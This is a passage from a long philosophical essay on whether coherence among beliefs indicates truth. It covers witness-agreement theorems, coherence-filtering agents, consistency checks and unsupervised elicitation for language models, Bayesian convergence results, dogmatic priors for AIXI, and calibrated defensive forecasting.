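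BonJour thought the witness example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Olsson assumed that, given whether John is guilty or innocent, one report doesn't affect the probability of the other. He also assumed that neither report alone changes the probability of John's guilt, so each is equally likely whether John is guilty or innocent. By the first assumption, the probability of getting both reports in either case is the product of their separate probabilities. That product is the same in both cases, so the two reports together don't change the probability of his guilt either.

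The first assumption is stronger than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, under which reports that are uninformative separately can be informative together. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, with a 10% chance that both witnesses are honest and know the culprit, and a 90% chance that both are liars who each accuse an innocent person at random. A single accusation is uninformative because a witness names the culprit with probability 0.1, the same as chance. But if both name John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 50%. They both name him with probability 0.1 if he is guilty, but only about 0.011 (0.9 × 1/81) if he is innocent, since both must then be liars who happen to pick him.

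BonJour was right that reports that provide no evidence individually can sometimes provide evidence when they agree. But in this example, agreement raises the probability only because the police already assume that the witnesses may both be honest and that liars would accuse different people. If the liars had agreed on a victim beforehand, the probability would stay at 10%.

Coherentists have several replies to the proof. Huemer himself later rejected both of its assumptions. He proposed weaker ones and showed that agreement can add support under them, though not that it must. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that each report leave the claim at a probability of 0.5, whatever its probability was before. But a witness who raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 10% to 50% has provided evidence in the ordinary sense. In *Witness agreement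 and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that coherentists reject only justification that doesn't come from other beliefs, and can accept that beliefs have individual credibility. That may well rescue coherentism as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help a mind become accurate through agreement alone, because the credibility must have some other source.

### Whether a more coherent story is more likely to be true

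In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that the more coherent of two stories is often not the more probable, even with other things being equal. Their reason was that adding a detail that explains the rest can make a story more coherent, but every added detail is another chance to be wrong.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly, which is a slightly odd combination. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and the three statements fit together. Yet all three can't be more likely to be true than just two of them.

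Luc Bovens and Olsson found the gap in this argument in 2002. It compares the probabilities of the statements by themselves and leaves out that somebody has reported them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 12 flightless birds (10 of them penguins), 488 birds that fly, 480 other animals that don't fly and 20 that do. Each witness is five times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both are right is about 6%. After Rick's report too, the probability that all three are right is about 20%. The three statements together are more probable after three reports than the first two were after two, so Klein and Warfield hadn't shown that a more coherent set of statements can be less likely to be true.

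Two later results do show it, even for independent witnesses who are all better than chance. Bovens and Hartmann proved theirs in 2003, assuming that every witness is equally reliable and that the two stories are equally probable before anyone reports them. Their proof uses pairs of stories where the witnesses' reliability determines which story is more probable after the reports. Ten numbered suspects are enough to build such a pair. In each column of the table, three witnesses name groups of suspects, and only suspect 1 is in all three groups.

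| | Groups that overlap a lot | Groups that overlap little |
|---|---|---|
| First witness | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second witness | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| Third witness | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 8, 9, 10 |
| Probability of suspect 1 if a witness is 5 times as likely to make a true report as a false one | 61% | 74% |
| The same if she is 1.25 times as likely | 15.5% | 14.8% |

With reliable witnesses, the reports that overlap little are stronger evidence against suspect 1, because any other suspect could be guilty only if two witnesses were wrong. In the other column, suspect 2, 3 or 4 could be guilty if just one witness were wrong. With unreliable witnesses, mistakes are so common that this difference matters less, and the reports in the other column become the stronger evidence. A measure of coherence depends only on the contents of the reports, so it ranks the two columns the same way however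 reliable the witnesses are. Whichever column it ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann had already concluded in their earlier paper that coherence can order only some pairs of stories.

Olsson's 2005 theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. He holds their initial reliability fixed, but lets the prior probability of what they say vary and lets hearers revise their trust in the witnesses after hearing them. Then any measure of coherence that doesn't score every case of full agreement alike will sometimes give a higher score to testimony that is less likely to be true. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for instance, gives a higher score to agreement on something less likely beforehand. Two witnesses who agree on one of five suspects score 5, and two who agree on one of two suspects score 2. But if each witness is reliable with probability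 0.3, the accused is guilty with probability 71% in the first case and 78% in the second. Witnesses are less likely to agree by luck when there are five suspects, but the accused also starts with a lower probability of guilt. If each witness is reliable with probability 0.8, guilt is slightly more probable in the case with five suspects.

Some philosophers accept these theorems and look for a weaker connection with truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost every established measure, greater coherence goes with higher probability in most cases. Others dispute the theorems' premises, especially what is held fixed when two stories are compared. But if enough is held fixed, according to the encyclopedia, coherence will indicate truth by definition. Angere's result seems more useful, but "most cases" means most of the cases his simulations generated, and he assumes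 that the witnesses are better than chance.

### Agents that reject what doesn't fit

Besides weighing agreement among reports they already have, people use it to decide what to believe next, and may ignore a report that clashes with everything else they think. Trpin and Justin (2025) simulated this habit in *Coherence and Reflective Luck*. Each simulated agent has a network of probabilities linking several propositions, and receives a stream of evidence about how those propositions depend on one another. One kind of agent accepts all the evidence, while the other rejects evidence that would greatly lower the coherence of its network. The researchers measured how far each agent's probabilities were from the true ones.

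When errors in the evidence were random, agents that filtered the evidence were more stable and often more accurate, because a random error usually clashes with what an agent already believes. The filter helped most when an agent's starting beliefs were fairly close to the truth. In some conditions it slowed learning, though the agents still became more accurate than they were at the start.

When the errors were systematic, the filter did harm. It could accept misleading evidence that fit an agent's distorted beliefs, and it rejected the evidence that might have corrected them. The agents' beliefs became stable but stayed wrong. Trpin and Justin therefore regard coherence as a rule of thumb that suits some environments. An agent can't easily find out which kind of environment it is in, because the filter rejects evidence that doesn't fit the agent's beliefs, whether those beliefs are true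 or false.

### Measurements in people and language models

Karvetski and colleagues (2013) and Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) combined probability judgments from several people and found that giving more weight to the more coherent people made the combined judgments more accurate. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), however, argued that incoherence does people little harm. Both could be right, because someone who is careful or well informed may be more coherent as well as more accurate. Coherence would then help identify good judges even if incoherence did little harm by itself.

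Experiments on language models can separate these possibilities, because researchers can alter a model's answers and see what happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models forecast the answers to 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that the researchers generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The models also answered sets of logically related questions, and the researchers scored the consistency of these answers with ten checks. One score was the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities, much like the bookmaker's profit in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument.

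The table gives the correlation between that score and the Brier score for some of the checks. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
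| P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of these correlations are strong, but they come from a small group of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, error rates on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks without knowing anything. For instance, if it gives 50% to every question, its probabilities for a statement and its negation always sum to 1.

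Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with related ones, calculated the consistent set of probabilities that a bettor would use against its answers, and took the forecast for the original question from that set. Consistency improved on the checks they had corrected for, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved.

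This result is consistent with the theorem that some coherent set of credences always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem is about the total score for a set of propositions, while the experiment measured accuracy on the original question. For example, moving from 0.6 in both A and not-A to 0.5 in each improves the total, but if A is true, the score on A gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for mutual support. It describes a program that uses a model to label statements as true or false without giving it any correct answers. The program starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks one statement at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the other labels, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to the same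 sum both being labelled true. It keeps changes that make the labels more consistent and easier to predict from one another, and occasionally keeps a change that makes them less so, to avoid getting stuck.

Llama 3 models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Their accuracy was 77.0% on solutions to school mathematics problems, against 78.1% with correct labels, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, against 92.0%. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels.

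Logical consistency can't explain these results by itself. Take the statements "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying". It is consistent to call either one true and the other false. The method picks the right labelling because the model has already learned a concept of harmlessness from its training text. When Wen and colleagues tested a concept the model couldn't have learned, an imaginary reader's preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Without the rule against contradictions, the method tended to give every item the same label, which makes the labels very easy to predict, and it did so almost every time on the task of comparing replies.

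Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods on harder material, including a substitute for Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute. One dataset contained political claims that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. No method did reliably well across the tests, and combining several helped only partly. This is a practical case of the alternative-systems objection. The same claims can be labelled coherently in more than one way, and a search for coherence finds the labelling that the model's training has made most prominent, whether or not it is true.

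Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work when they do. They treat the trained model as a prior over complete sets of answers and measure a set's coherence by its probability under that prior. They consider learners that have a few correct answers and use a prior to choose the rest. Their main theorem is that the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. A model trained on an enormous amount of text is the best available approximation to such a prior. The paper's experiments are preliminary, but its explanation, that the search draws out information the model already learned in training, fits the results of both Wen and Canavan.

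### Minds that evidence has already shaped

Everyone in the human studies had spent a lifetime learning from the world, and all the language models had trained on text by people who had done the same. Such learning can make a mind's beliefs both more accurate and more coherent, because true beliefs are always consistent with one another. Coherence and accuracy would then be correlated without either causing the other. The correlation is useful for choosing between two forecasters that learned this way, but we can infer little from it about minds that no evidence has shaped, or that learn from evidence very differently.

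Every perfectly consistent forecaster has a mirror image, which gives each event the probability that the original gives to the event not happening. For compound questions, the mirror swaps each event for its negation, so its probability for "A and B" is the original's probability for "neither A nor B". The mirror also obeys the laws of probability, so it passes all ten consistency checks. But if the original gives 0.8 to everything that happens, its Brier score is 0.04 per question, while the mirror gives 0.2 and scores 0.64. Their average score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

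Nobody has trained a forecaster like the mirror, so none appeared in the sample that Paleka and colleagues tested. If every forecaster in a population had a mirror image, a perfect record on the checks wouldn't show which of the two to trust. The method of Wen and colleagues wouldn't help either, because on a model that had learned everything in mirror image, it would return the opposite labels and score them just as highly.

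## How far evidence corrects a bad prior

If a forecaster had learned the opposite of the truth about everything, events would soon begin to count against its beliefs. Whether it recovered would depend on how much weight its prior gave to the truth and how strongly each observation favoured the truth over its false beliefs.

### The price in observations

A mind that conditions can compare two hypotheses by multiplying its odds by a ratio:

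new odds = old odds × P(observation | first hypothesis) / P(observation | second hypothesis)

The ratios from successive observations multiply, so it is easier to take their logarithms to base 2 and add them. Evidence worth one bit doubles the odds. Suppose a coin lands heads 68% of the time and a mind believes it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.68/0.5 and each tail by 0.32/0.5, for an average gain of about 0.1 bit per toss.

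A mind that gives the truth a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, needs ten bits of evidence to reach even odds. If each observation provides 0.1 bit, that takes about 100 observations. With a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 301 zeros after the decimal point, it takes about 10,000. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the improbability, so evidence can overcome priors that look hopeless.

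| Bits short of even odds | Observations at 0.1 bit each | Time at one per second | Time at one per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Under 2 minutes | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | Under 3 hours | 27 years |
| 1 million | 10 million | Nearly 4 months | 27,000 years |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 317 years | 27 million years |

Even an anti-inductive mind can recover if it gives a little weight to an inductive rule. The backward learner gives no weight to Laplace's rule, but suppose another mind gives Laplace's rule a probability of one in a million and the backward rule the rest. Laplace's rule gives n red balls in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), and the backward rule gives them 1/(n + 1)!, so the odds move towards Laplace's rule by a factor of n!. After ten red balls, that factor is 3,628,800, which puts Laplace's rule ahead by 3.6 to 1. If its initial probability had been 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰,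 168 red balls would have been enough to put it ahead. In the discussion under *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky points out that a mixture of priors is itself a coherent prior, and can learn whatever any of its parts could learn, given slightly more evidence.

The same arithmetic limits how much a bad prior can add to a mind's total loss, however many observations it makes. Let the loss on each observation be −log₂ of the probability the mind gave to what happened, so that a forecast of 1/2 means a loss of one bit and a forecast of 1/4 a loss of two. The total loss is then −log₂ of the probability the mind gave to the whole sequence. That probability is a weighted average over the mind's hypotheses, so it is at least w times the sequence's probability under the truth, where w is the weight the prior gave to the truth. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) uses this inequality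 in its proofs. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the mind loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than it would have lost if it had known the truth from the start.

For a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 1,000 bits. If the true sequence involves no chance, the mind will give what comes next a probability below 1/2 fewer than 1,000 times in total. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related limit for the length-weighted prior. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the forecast errors (1 minus the probability given to what happened) add up to at most K ln 2 over all time, or about 693 for a program of 1,000 bits. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to the truth.

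These limits apply to totals and don't restrict timing. An observation provides zero bits of evidence if the truth and its rival predict it equally well, so a mind can wait a very long time for the evidence that would correct it. The proofs in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* also assume that the truth is among the mind's hypotheses and that the mind's decisions don't influence its environment.

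### Certain to converge, by its own prior

A mind that is unsure of a coin's bias may spread its prior over every value from 0 to 1, so that each exact value has probability zero. Joseph Doob proved a convergence theorem in 1949 that covers this case. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives its conditions: the truth is drawn at random from the mind's own prior, the observations are generated independently from that truth, and no two hypotheses give the same probabilities to every observation. Under these conditions, the mind's beliefs will, with probability 1, concentrate ever more closely around the truth as observations accumulate.

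The proof uses the fact that a mind can't expect its credence in a hypothesis to rise or fall on average when it conditions on evidence. Doob had shown that a bounded quantity with this property must converge. Endless data determine the frequency of every outcome, and therefore which hypothesis is true, so the credences converge on that hypothesis.

Miller argues that a well-chosen prior can guarantee convergence for a very large set of truths. If a finite list of numbers describes the truth and the prior gives every possible list some density, the truths for which convergence fails have a total volume of zero. He says critics miss this point when they object that a prior with all its weight on one hypothesis also satisfies the theorem, even though a mind that holds it never learns anything. He grants that one can't tell from the theorem whether convergence fails for any particular truth,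 and that with infinitely many unknown numbers it can fail for many truths even when the prior looks sensible.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement between minds. Suppose Anna gives positive probability to every event that Ben does. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, Ben then assigns probability 1 to the event that their forecasts of the entire future converge as they watch the same events. If Ben also gives positive probability to every event that Anna does, she assigns probability 1 to this convergence too.

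Two priors about sunrise that Costa discusses illustrate the condition. Suppose Ben follows Laplace and gives zero probability to the sun's rising forever, while Anna follows Jeffreys and gives it a probability of one half. Ben is sure that one day the sun won't rise. A missed sunrise would refute Anna's extra hypothesis and leave them with identical beliefs, so he expects them to agree. But if the sun keeps rising, Anna becomes almost certain that it will rise forever, while Ben stays at zero. They agree more and more closely about tomorrow, but never about the whole future. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on what is possible is essentially necessary for merging.

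Merging with Ben means converging to the truth if his probabilities are the true ones, but otherwise the two people only come to agree with each other. Two minds that give probability zero to the same truth can satisfy the theorem and both be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) likewise notes that the theorem, read in the Bayesian way, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

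In both theorems, "with probability 1" refers to probability under the mind's own prior, as in Dawid's theorem on calibration. A mind with a terrible prior is therefore as certain of converging as a mind with an excellent one. The statistician David Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature picks the truth by a random process whose probabilities are known. But if the truth is fixed and the prior is only a convenient choice, one needs to know for which truths the method fails.

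### Priors that unlimited evidence doesn't correct

A maximum-entropy prior assigns equal probability to all sequences, so evidence never changes its forecasts. The weight on the sequence that actually occurs halves with every digit, so after n digits the limit on losses is n bits, no lower than the loss from forecasting 1/2 every time. Yudkowsky compares the prior to a camera and experience to light. A rock in the same light forms no picture, even though nearly all the information in a picture comes from the light.

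Freedman proved in 1963 that, for a die with finitely many faces, a mind's beliefs converge to the truth exactly when its prior gives positive weight to every range of hypotheses around the truth, however narrow. Almost any open-minded prior meets this condition.

This guarantee fails when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Consider a die with faces 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, where each roll gives the number of tries needed to succeed at something with a 1/4 chance of success each time. The average roll is 4. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior, constructed by Freedman, that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. A mind with this prior nevertheless becomes certain that the chance of success is 3/4, and therefore that the average roll is 4/3, even though the rolls it sees keep averaging 4.

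A simple prior of this kind shows how that can happen. It gives almost all its weight to the false die with the 3/4 chance and divides the rest among hypotheses numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The k-th hypothesis gives faces 1 to k their true relative frequencies and rules out every higher face. These hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as k grows, but the k-th has a weight of only 1 in 2^(10ᵏ). The hypothesis with k = 10 starts ten billion bits behind the false die and gains only a few bits per roll, and a face above 10 refutes it within 18 rolls on average. Hypotheses with larger k survive more rolls, but the number of bits they must gain grows much faster than the number of rolls they survive. No roll can refute the false die, because it allows every face.

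Freedman's explanation is that the mind has seen only finitely many faces and must draw conclusions about all of them, so a strong prejudice about the rare ones can be disastrous. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem whose conditions exclude such cases. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) compares it with Doob's. Schwartz's theorem requires that, however small a loss is chosen, the prior gives positive weight to hypotheses that lose fewer bits than that per observation relative to the truth. It also requires that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from hypotheses further away. In the example, every hypothesis near the truth gives probability zero to something that will happen, so it eventually loses infinitely many bits.

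In 1965 Freedman proved that beliefs typically fail to converge to the truth, in the sense that the pairs of prior and truth for which they do converge form a meagre set. Belot uses the same topological sense of "typical" for calibration, and both results have the same weakness, because a meagre set can have probability 1.

Some families of priors converge for every truth about the endless die. One construction starts with a stick of length 1, representing the total probability. A random share breaks off for face 1, then a random share of the remainder for face 2, and so on, with each share independent of the others. The mind can then learn each share as it would learn the bias of a separate coin, from how often the die lands on that face when it doesn't land on a lower one. The widely used Dirichlet priors belong to this family. Freedman also showed that a mind can hold almost any opinion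 about the first N faces and leave the rest to stick-breaking, so any prior that fails to converge for some truths has another very close to it that converges for all of them.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that a prior proposed by a practising Bayesian can fail to lead to the right answer. They were responding to a common reaction to Freedman's earlier examples, which was that nobody would use such a prior. The task is to find the centre of a symmetric distribution from repeated measurements, with a Dirichlet prior for the unknown pattern of errors. For some patterns with three humps, the estimate keeps moving between two wrong values on either side of the centre, however many measurements there are, even though the ordinary average of the measurements converges to the centre.

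A small change in a prior can determine whether evidence corrects it. Diaconis and Freedman (1998) consider a mind that predicts a quantity from an endless list of yes-or-no facts in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*. The mind mixes groups of hypotheses that use only the first fact, only the first two, and so on. If the prior within each group is a bell curve, the mind converges to the truth, whatever the truth is. If the prior is flat, the mind usually fails to converge, even though a flat prior might look more modest.

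They also recommend a check that a mind could run on itself. The mind invents some data, works out what it would believe after seeing them, and asks whether it would be content with that belief. In the measuring problem, this would expose the fault before any real data arrived. It wouldn't help a backward learner, who would find nothing wrong with the imagined results.

### When every hypothesis is false

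Demski's mind considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. If the coin is fair, both are false. The chance that the mind favours one over the other by at least 1,000 to 1 is 37% after 100 tosses and 93% after 10,000, so more evidence makes the mind more confident without making it more correct. The hypothesis it favours also changes about 40 times on average in the first 10,000 tosses.

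The limit on losses still holds relative to the hypotheses the mind has. Each began with a weight of 1/2, so the mind never loses more than one bit more than the better of them. But it gave the fair coin a weight of zero, so there is no limit on how much more it can lose than that hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses it has typically lost about 800 bits more than a mind that gave heads a probability of 1/2 every time. If it had given the fair coin one chance in a million, the fair coin would usually have had the most weight after a few hundred tosses.

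The mind keeps switching endlessly only if the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the excess of heads over tails grows by 0.02 per toss on average, and the mind eventually becomes permanently certain of 2/3. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a critical essay on LessWrong, describes this as the usual result when the truth is not among the hypotheses considered. Beliefs converge on the hypothesis whose predictions score closest to those of the truth, measured in bits per observation, and the mind's stated margins of error may contain the truth less often than they should.

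A mind with the length-weighted prior avoids all this if some program generates the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls that a very weak assumption. Demski agrees that there is strong evidence for a mathematical universe, but in *Reflective Bayesianism* he regards it as a fact that could have been otherwise.

### When a mind avoids the test

Unlike the minds discussed so far, which only observe, a mind that acts influences what evidence it gets. It can miss the truth even when the truth is among its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

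"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any policy a computer could follow, such as always turning left. The prior includes a hypothesis on which the world looks perfectly normal as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose this hypothesis starts with odds of 100 to 1 over an ordinary mixture of all computable environments.

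While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so each observation provides zero bits of evidence and the odds stay at 100 to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most 1/101, slightly under 0.01, from deviating. It obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Odds of 100 to 1 amount to less than seven bits, so a spectator who gained 0.1 bit per observation could bring them to even in about 70 observations. The agent's odds stay the same because it could only observe something informative by deviating, which it never does.

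The result can be worse than acting at random. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly and the policy gets every third digit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior averages 1/3 per digit, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. The agent's forecasts of its own rewards still converge to the truth, so it is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

Leike and Hutter also show that a favourite defence of AIXI gives no reason to prefer it to any other policy. Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But the same is true of every policy, since for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the others. Being undominated is a similarly weak merit of coherent credences.

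The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration. Whatever its prior, its reward, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable from the situation it is in. An agent that has walked into a trap can meet this standard by doing as well as is possible inside the trap. BayesExp must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A reflectively coherent agent with a dogmatic prior would remove the added exploration, because it lowers the agent's own expected reward.

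Later work describes the same problem and proposes the same remedy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and suggests Thompson sampling. In this method, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with the dogmatic prior would then try something else about one time in a hundred. A single deviation would refute the threat if it were false, but would be fatal if the threat were real.

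If an agent can always get from any situation to any other, and it looks further and further ahead as time passes, ordinary maximisation of expected reward approaches the best possible result without extra exploration. Evidence corrects a bad prior much more easily where mistakes are reversible.

### Eventual convergence and finite lives

In the discussion under *Inductive Bias*, a commenter raised Diaconis and Freedman's examples against Yudkowsky's account of learning. Yudkowsky said he hadn't read the paper, but he called himself an "infinite set atheist" and added that a mind with a poor prior can easily fail to learn in any case. The commenter replied that a finite mind considering a great many possibilities can wander for a very long time without converging. Diaconis and Freedman similarly expect the oscillation to appear in large finite samples when there are many unknown quantities,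 and they warn that "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

Doubts about infinity count at least as much against the reassuring theorems. Doob's result and Blackwell and Dubins's describe what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity, so they don't constrain what a mind believes after any particular number of observations.

Some results apply to finite lives. In *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, Diaconis and Freedman (1990) calculate how close a mind's beliefs must be to the observed frequencies after n throws of a die with a fixed number of faces. Their result holds for every possible sequence of throws, provided the prior gives at least a minimum weight to every reasonable range of hypotheses. The limit of log₂(1/w) bits also holds at every moment, but it's useful only if it is small compared with the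 mind's lifetime. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the number of digits an agent will ever see, the theory doesn't guarantee that the agent will get even one of them right.

Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so a mind that got 0.1 bit of relevant evidence every second would gather about 250 million bits in that time. That would correct the first three priors in the table but not the last. Much of what people want to know yields evidence far more slowly. If a mind applies the backward rule to sunrises and gives Laplace's rule a prior weight of 2^(-10 billion), the evidence will put Laplace's rule ahead after about a million years of daily sunrises. The mind does eventually converge, but every morning after the first in an ordinary lifetime, it would expect the sun not to rise.

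## Coherence that is tested against outcomes

A mind that every morning for a million years has expected the sun not to rise has a long record of failure, but its prior gives that record almost no weight. Some forecasting methods work directly from the record, without a prior over courses of experience. Their guarantees hold whatever happens, whereas Dawid's and Doob's theorems hold only with probability 1 under the forecaster's own prior.

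### Calibrated in any weather

Oakes's adversary defeats any forecaster who announces exact probabilities, by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this defeat by choosing forecasts partly at random, as long as the adversary must fix the weather before seeing which forecast is drawn. The adversary can still know the method and the odds of each forecast. Their result applied only to the infinite long run, according to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), but later authors proved versions for finite periods.

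The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a forecaster who gives each day's chance of snow as one of ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). A band is in order if the share of snowy days among the days she announced it falls within the band, as when it has snowed on 45% of the days she announced 40–50%. Whenever some band is in order or unused, she announces such a band. If every band is out of order, the lowest must have had too much snow, since it can't snow on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest must have had too little. So some band with too much snow must be just below a band with too little.

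Suppose these are 40–50% and 50–60%, which meet at 50%. It has snowed on 6 more of the lower band's days than a 50% rate would give, and on 3 fewer of the upper band's. She announces the lower band with probability 1/3 and the upper with probability 2/3, so that the errors balance (6 × 1/3 = 3 × 2/3). Snow would add half a day to the lower band's error or take half a day off the upper band's, depending on which she had announced. A dry day would do the reverse. The squared errors sum to 6² + 3² = 45 before today's weather, and their expected sum afterward is 45.25 whether it snows or not.

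The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing the weather. The sum of squares grows by at most 1 a day on average, so after 10,000 days it averages no more than 10,000. The error in any band is then at most about 100 days, or 1% of the total, and this percentage keeps shrinking as the number of days grows.

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, gave a very short proof that needs no randomness. A gambler called Skeptic starts with $1 and tests the forecasts by betting against them. If the forecast is p, a ticket costs p and pays $1 if it snows. Before hearing the forecast, Skeptic announces a rule S(p) for how many tickets he will buy at each price, with negative numbers for sales. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast makes only a tiny change in the bet. His gain is

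S(p) × (y − p),

where y is 1 if it snows and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster looks for a p at which S(p) is zero, and if she finds one, no money changes hands. If there is none, S must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. If it is always positive, she forecasts 1, and Skeptic pays a full dollar for tickets that pay a dollar at most. If it is always negative, she forecasts 0, and he sells his tickets for nothing. Either way, his capital never rises.

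To get calibration out of this, one gives Skeptic a strategy that would make him rich if the forecasts were miscalibrated. For example, he could divide his dollar equally among 100 accounts, two for each of 50 levels of forecast, with one betting on snow and the other against it. Whenever the forecast is close to an account's level, the account trades tickets with a total payout of 1% of its money. Since Skeptic's total never exceeds $1, no account can grow more than a hundredfold. After N forecasts near a given level, the average error there is then at most about

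ln(100) / (0.01 × N) + 0.01.

For 50,000 forecasts near 70%, that is just under two percentage points.

Against Oakes's adversary, this method's forecasts approach 50%. It snows when the forecast is slightly below 50% and doesn't when it is slightly above. Someone who could read the forecasts exactly would notice the pattern, but continuous bets can't distinguish 49.9999% from 50.0001%. The forecaster needs randomness only against tests that can make such distinctions. *Predictions as statements and decisions* contains a more general lemma by Takemura, which covers forecasts with many possible outcomes instead of two.

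### What a calibrated forecaster can fail to know

The forecaster's success is no evidence that she knows anything about the weather, because she would succeed whatever the weather did. The simplest test that Vovk and colleagues consider requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of snowy days. To pass it, she says 100% if there have been more snowy days so far than her forecasts add up to, and 0% if there have been fewer. Suppose she also says 0% when the two are equal, and it snows every other day, starting with the first. She says 0% and it snows, then she says 100% and it stays dry, and so on forever. Her average forecast is 50% and it snows on half the days, so she passes, but her Brier score is 1 per day, the worst possible.

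Testing each level of forecast separately would expose her, but it would not expose someone who says 50% every day. Vovk and colleagues therefore suggest letting Skeptic also base his bets on other available information. If he can use yesterday's weather, she has to be calibrated separately on days after snow and days after dry weather. When snowy and dry days alternate, this pushes her forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and she becomes accurate. Her accuracy depends on both a regularity in the weather and a test that can detect it. If yesterday's weather had no bearing on today's, the same test would not make her more accurate.

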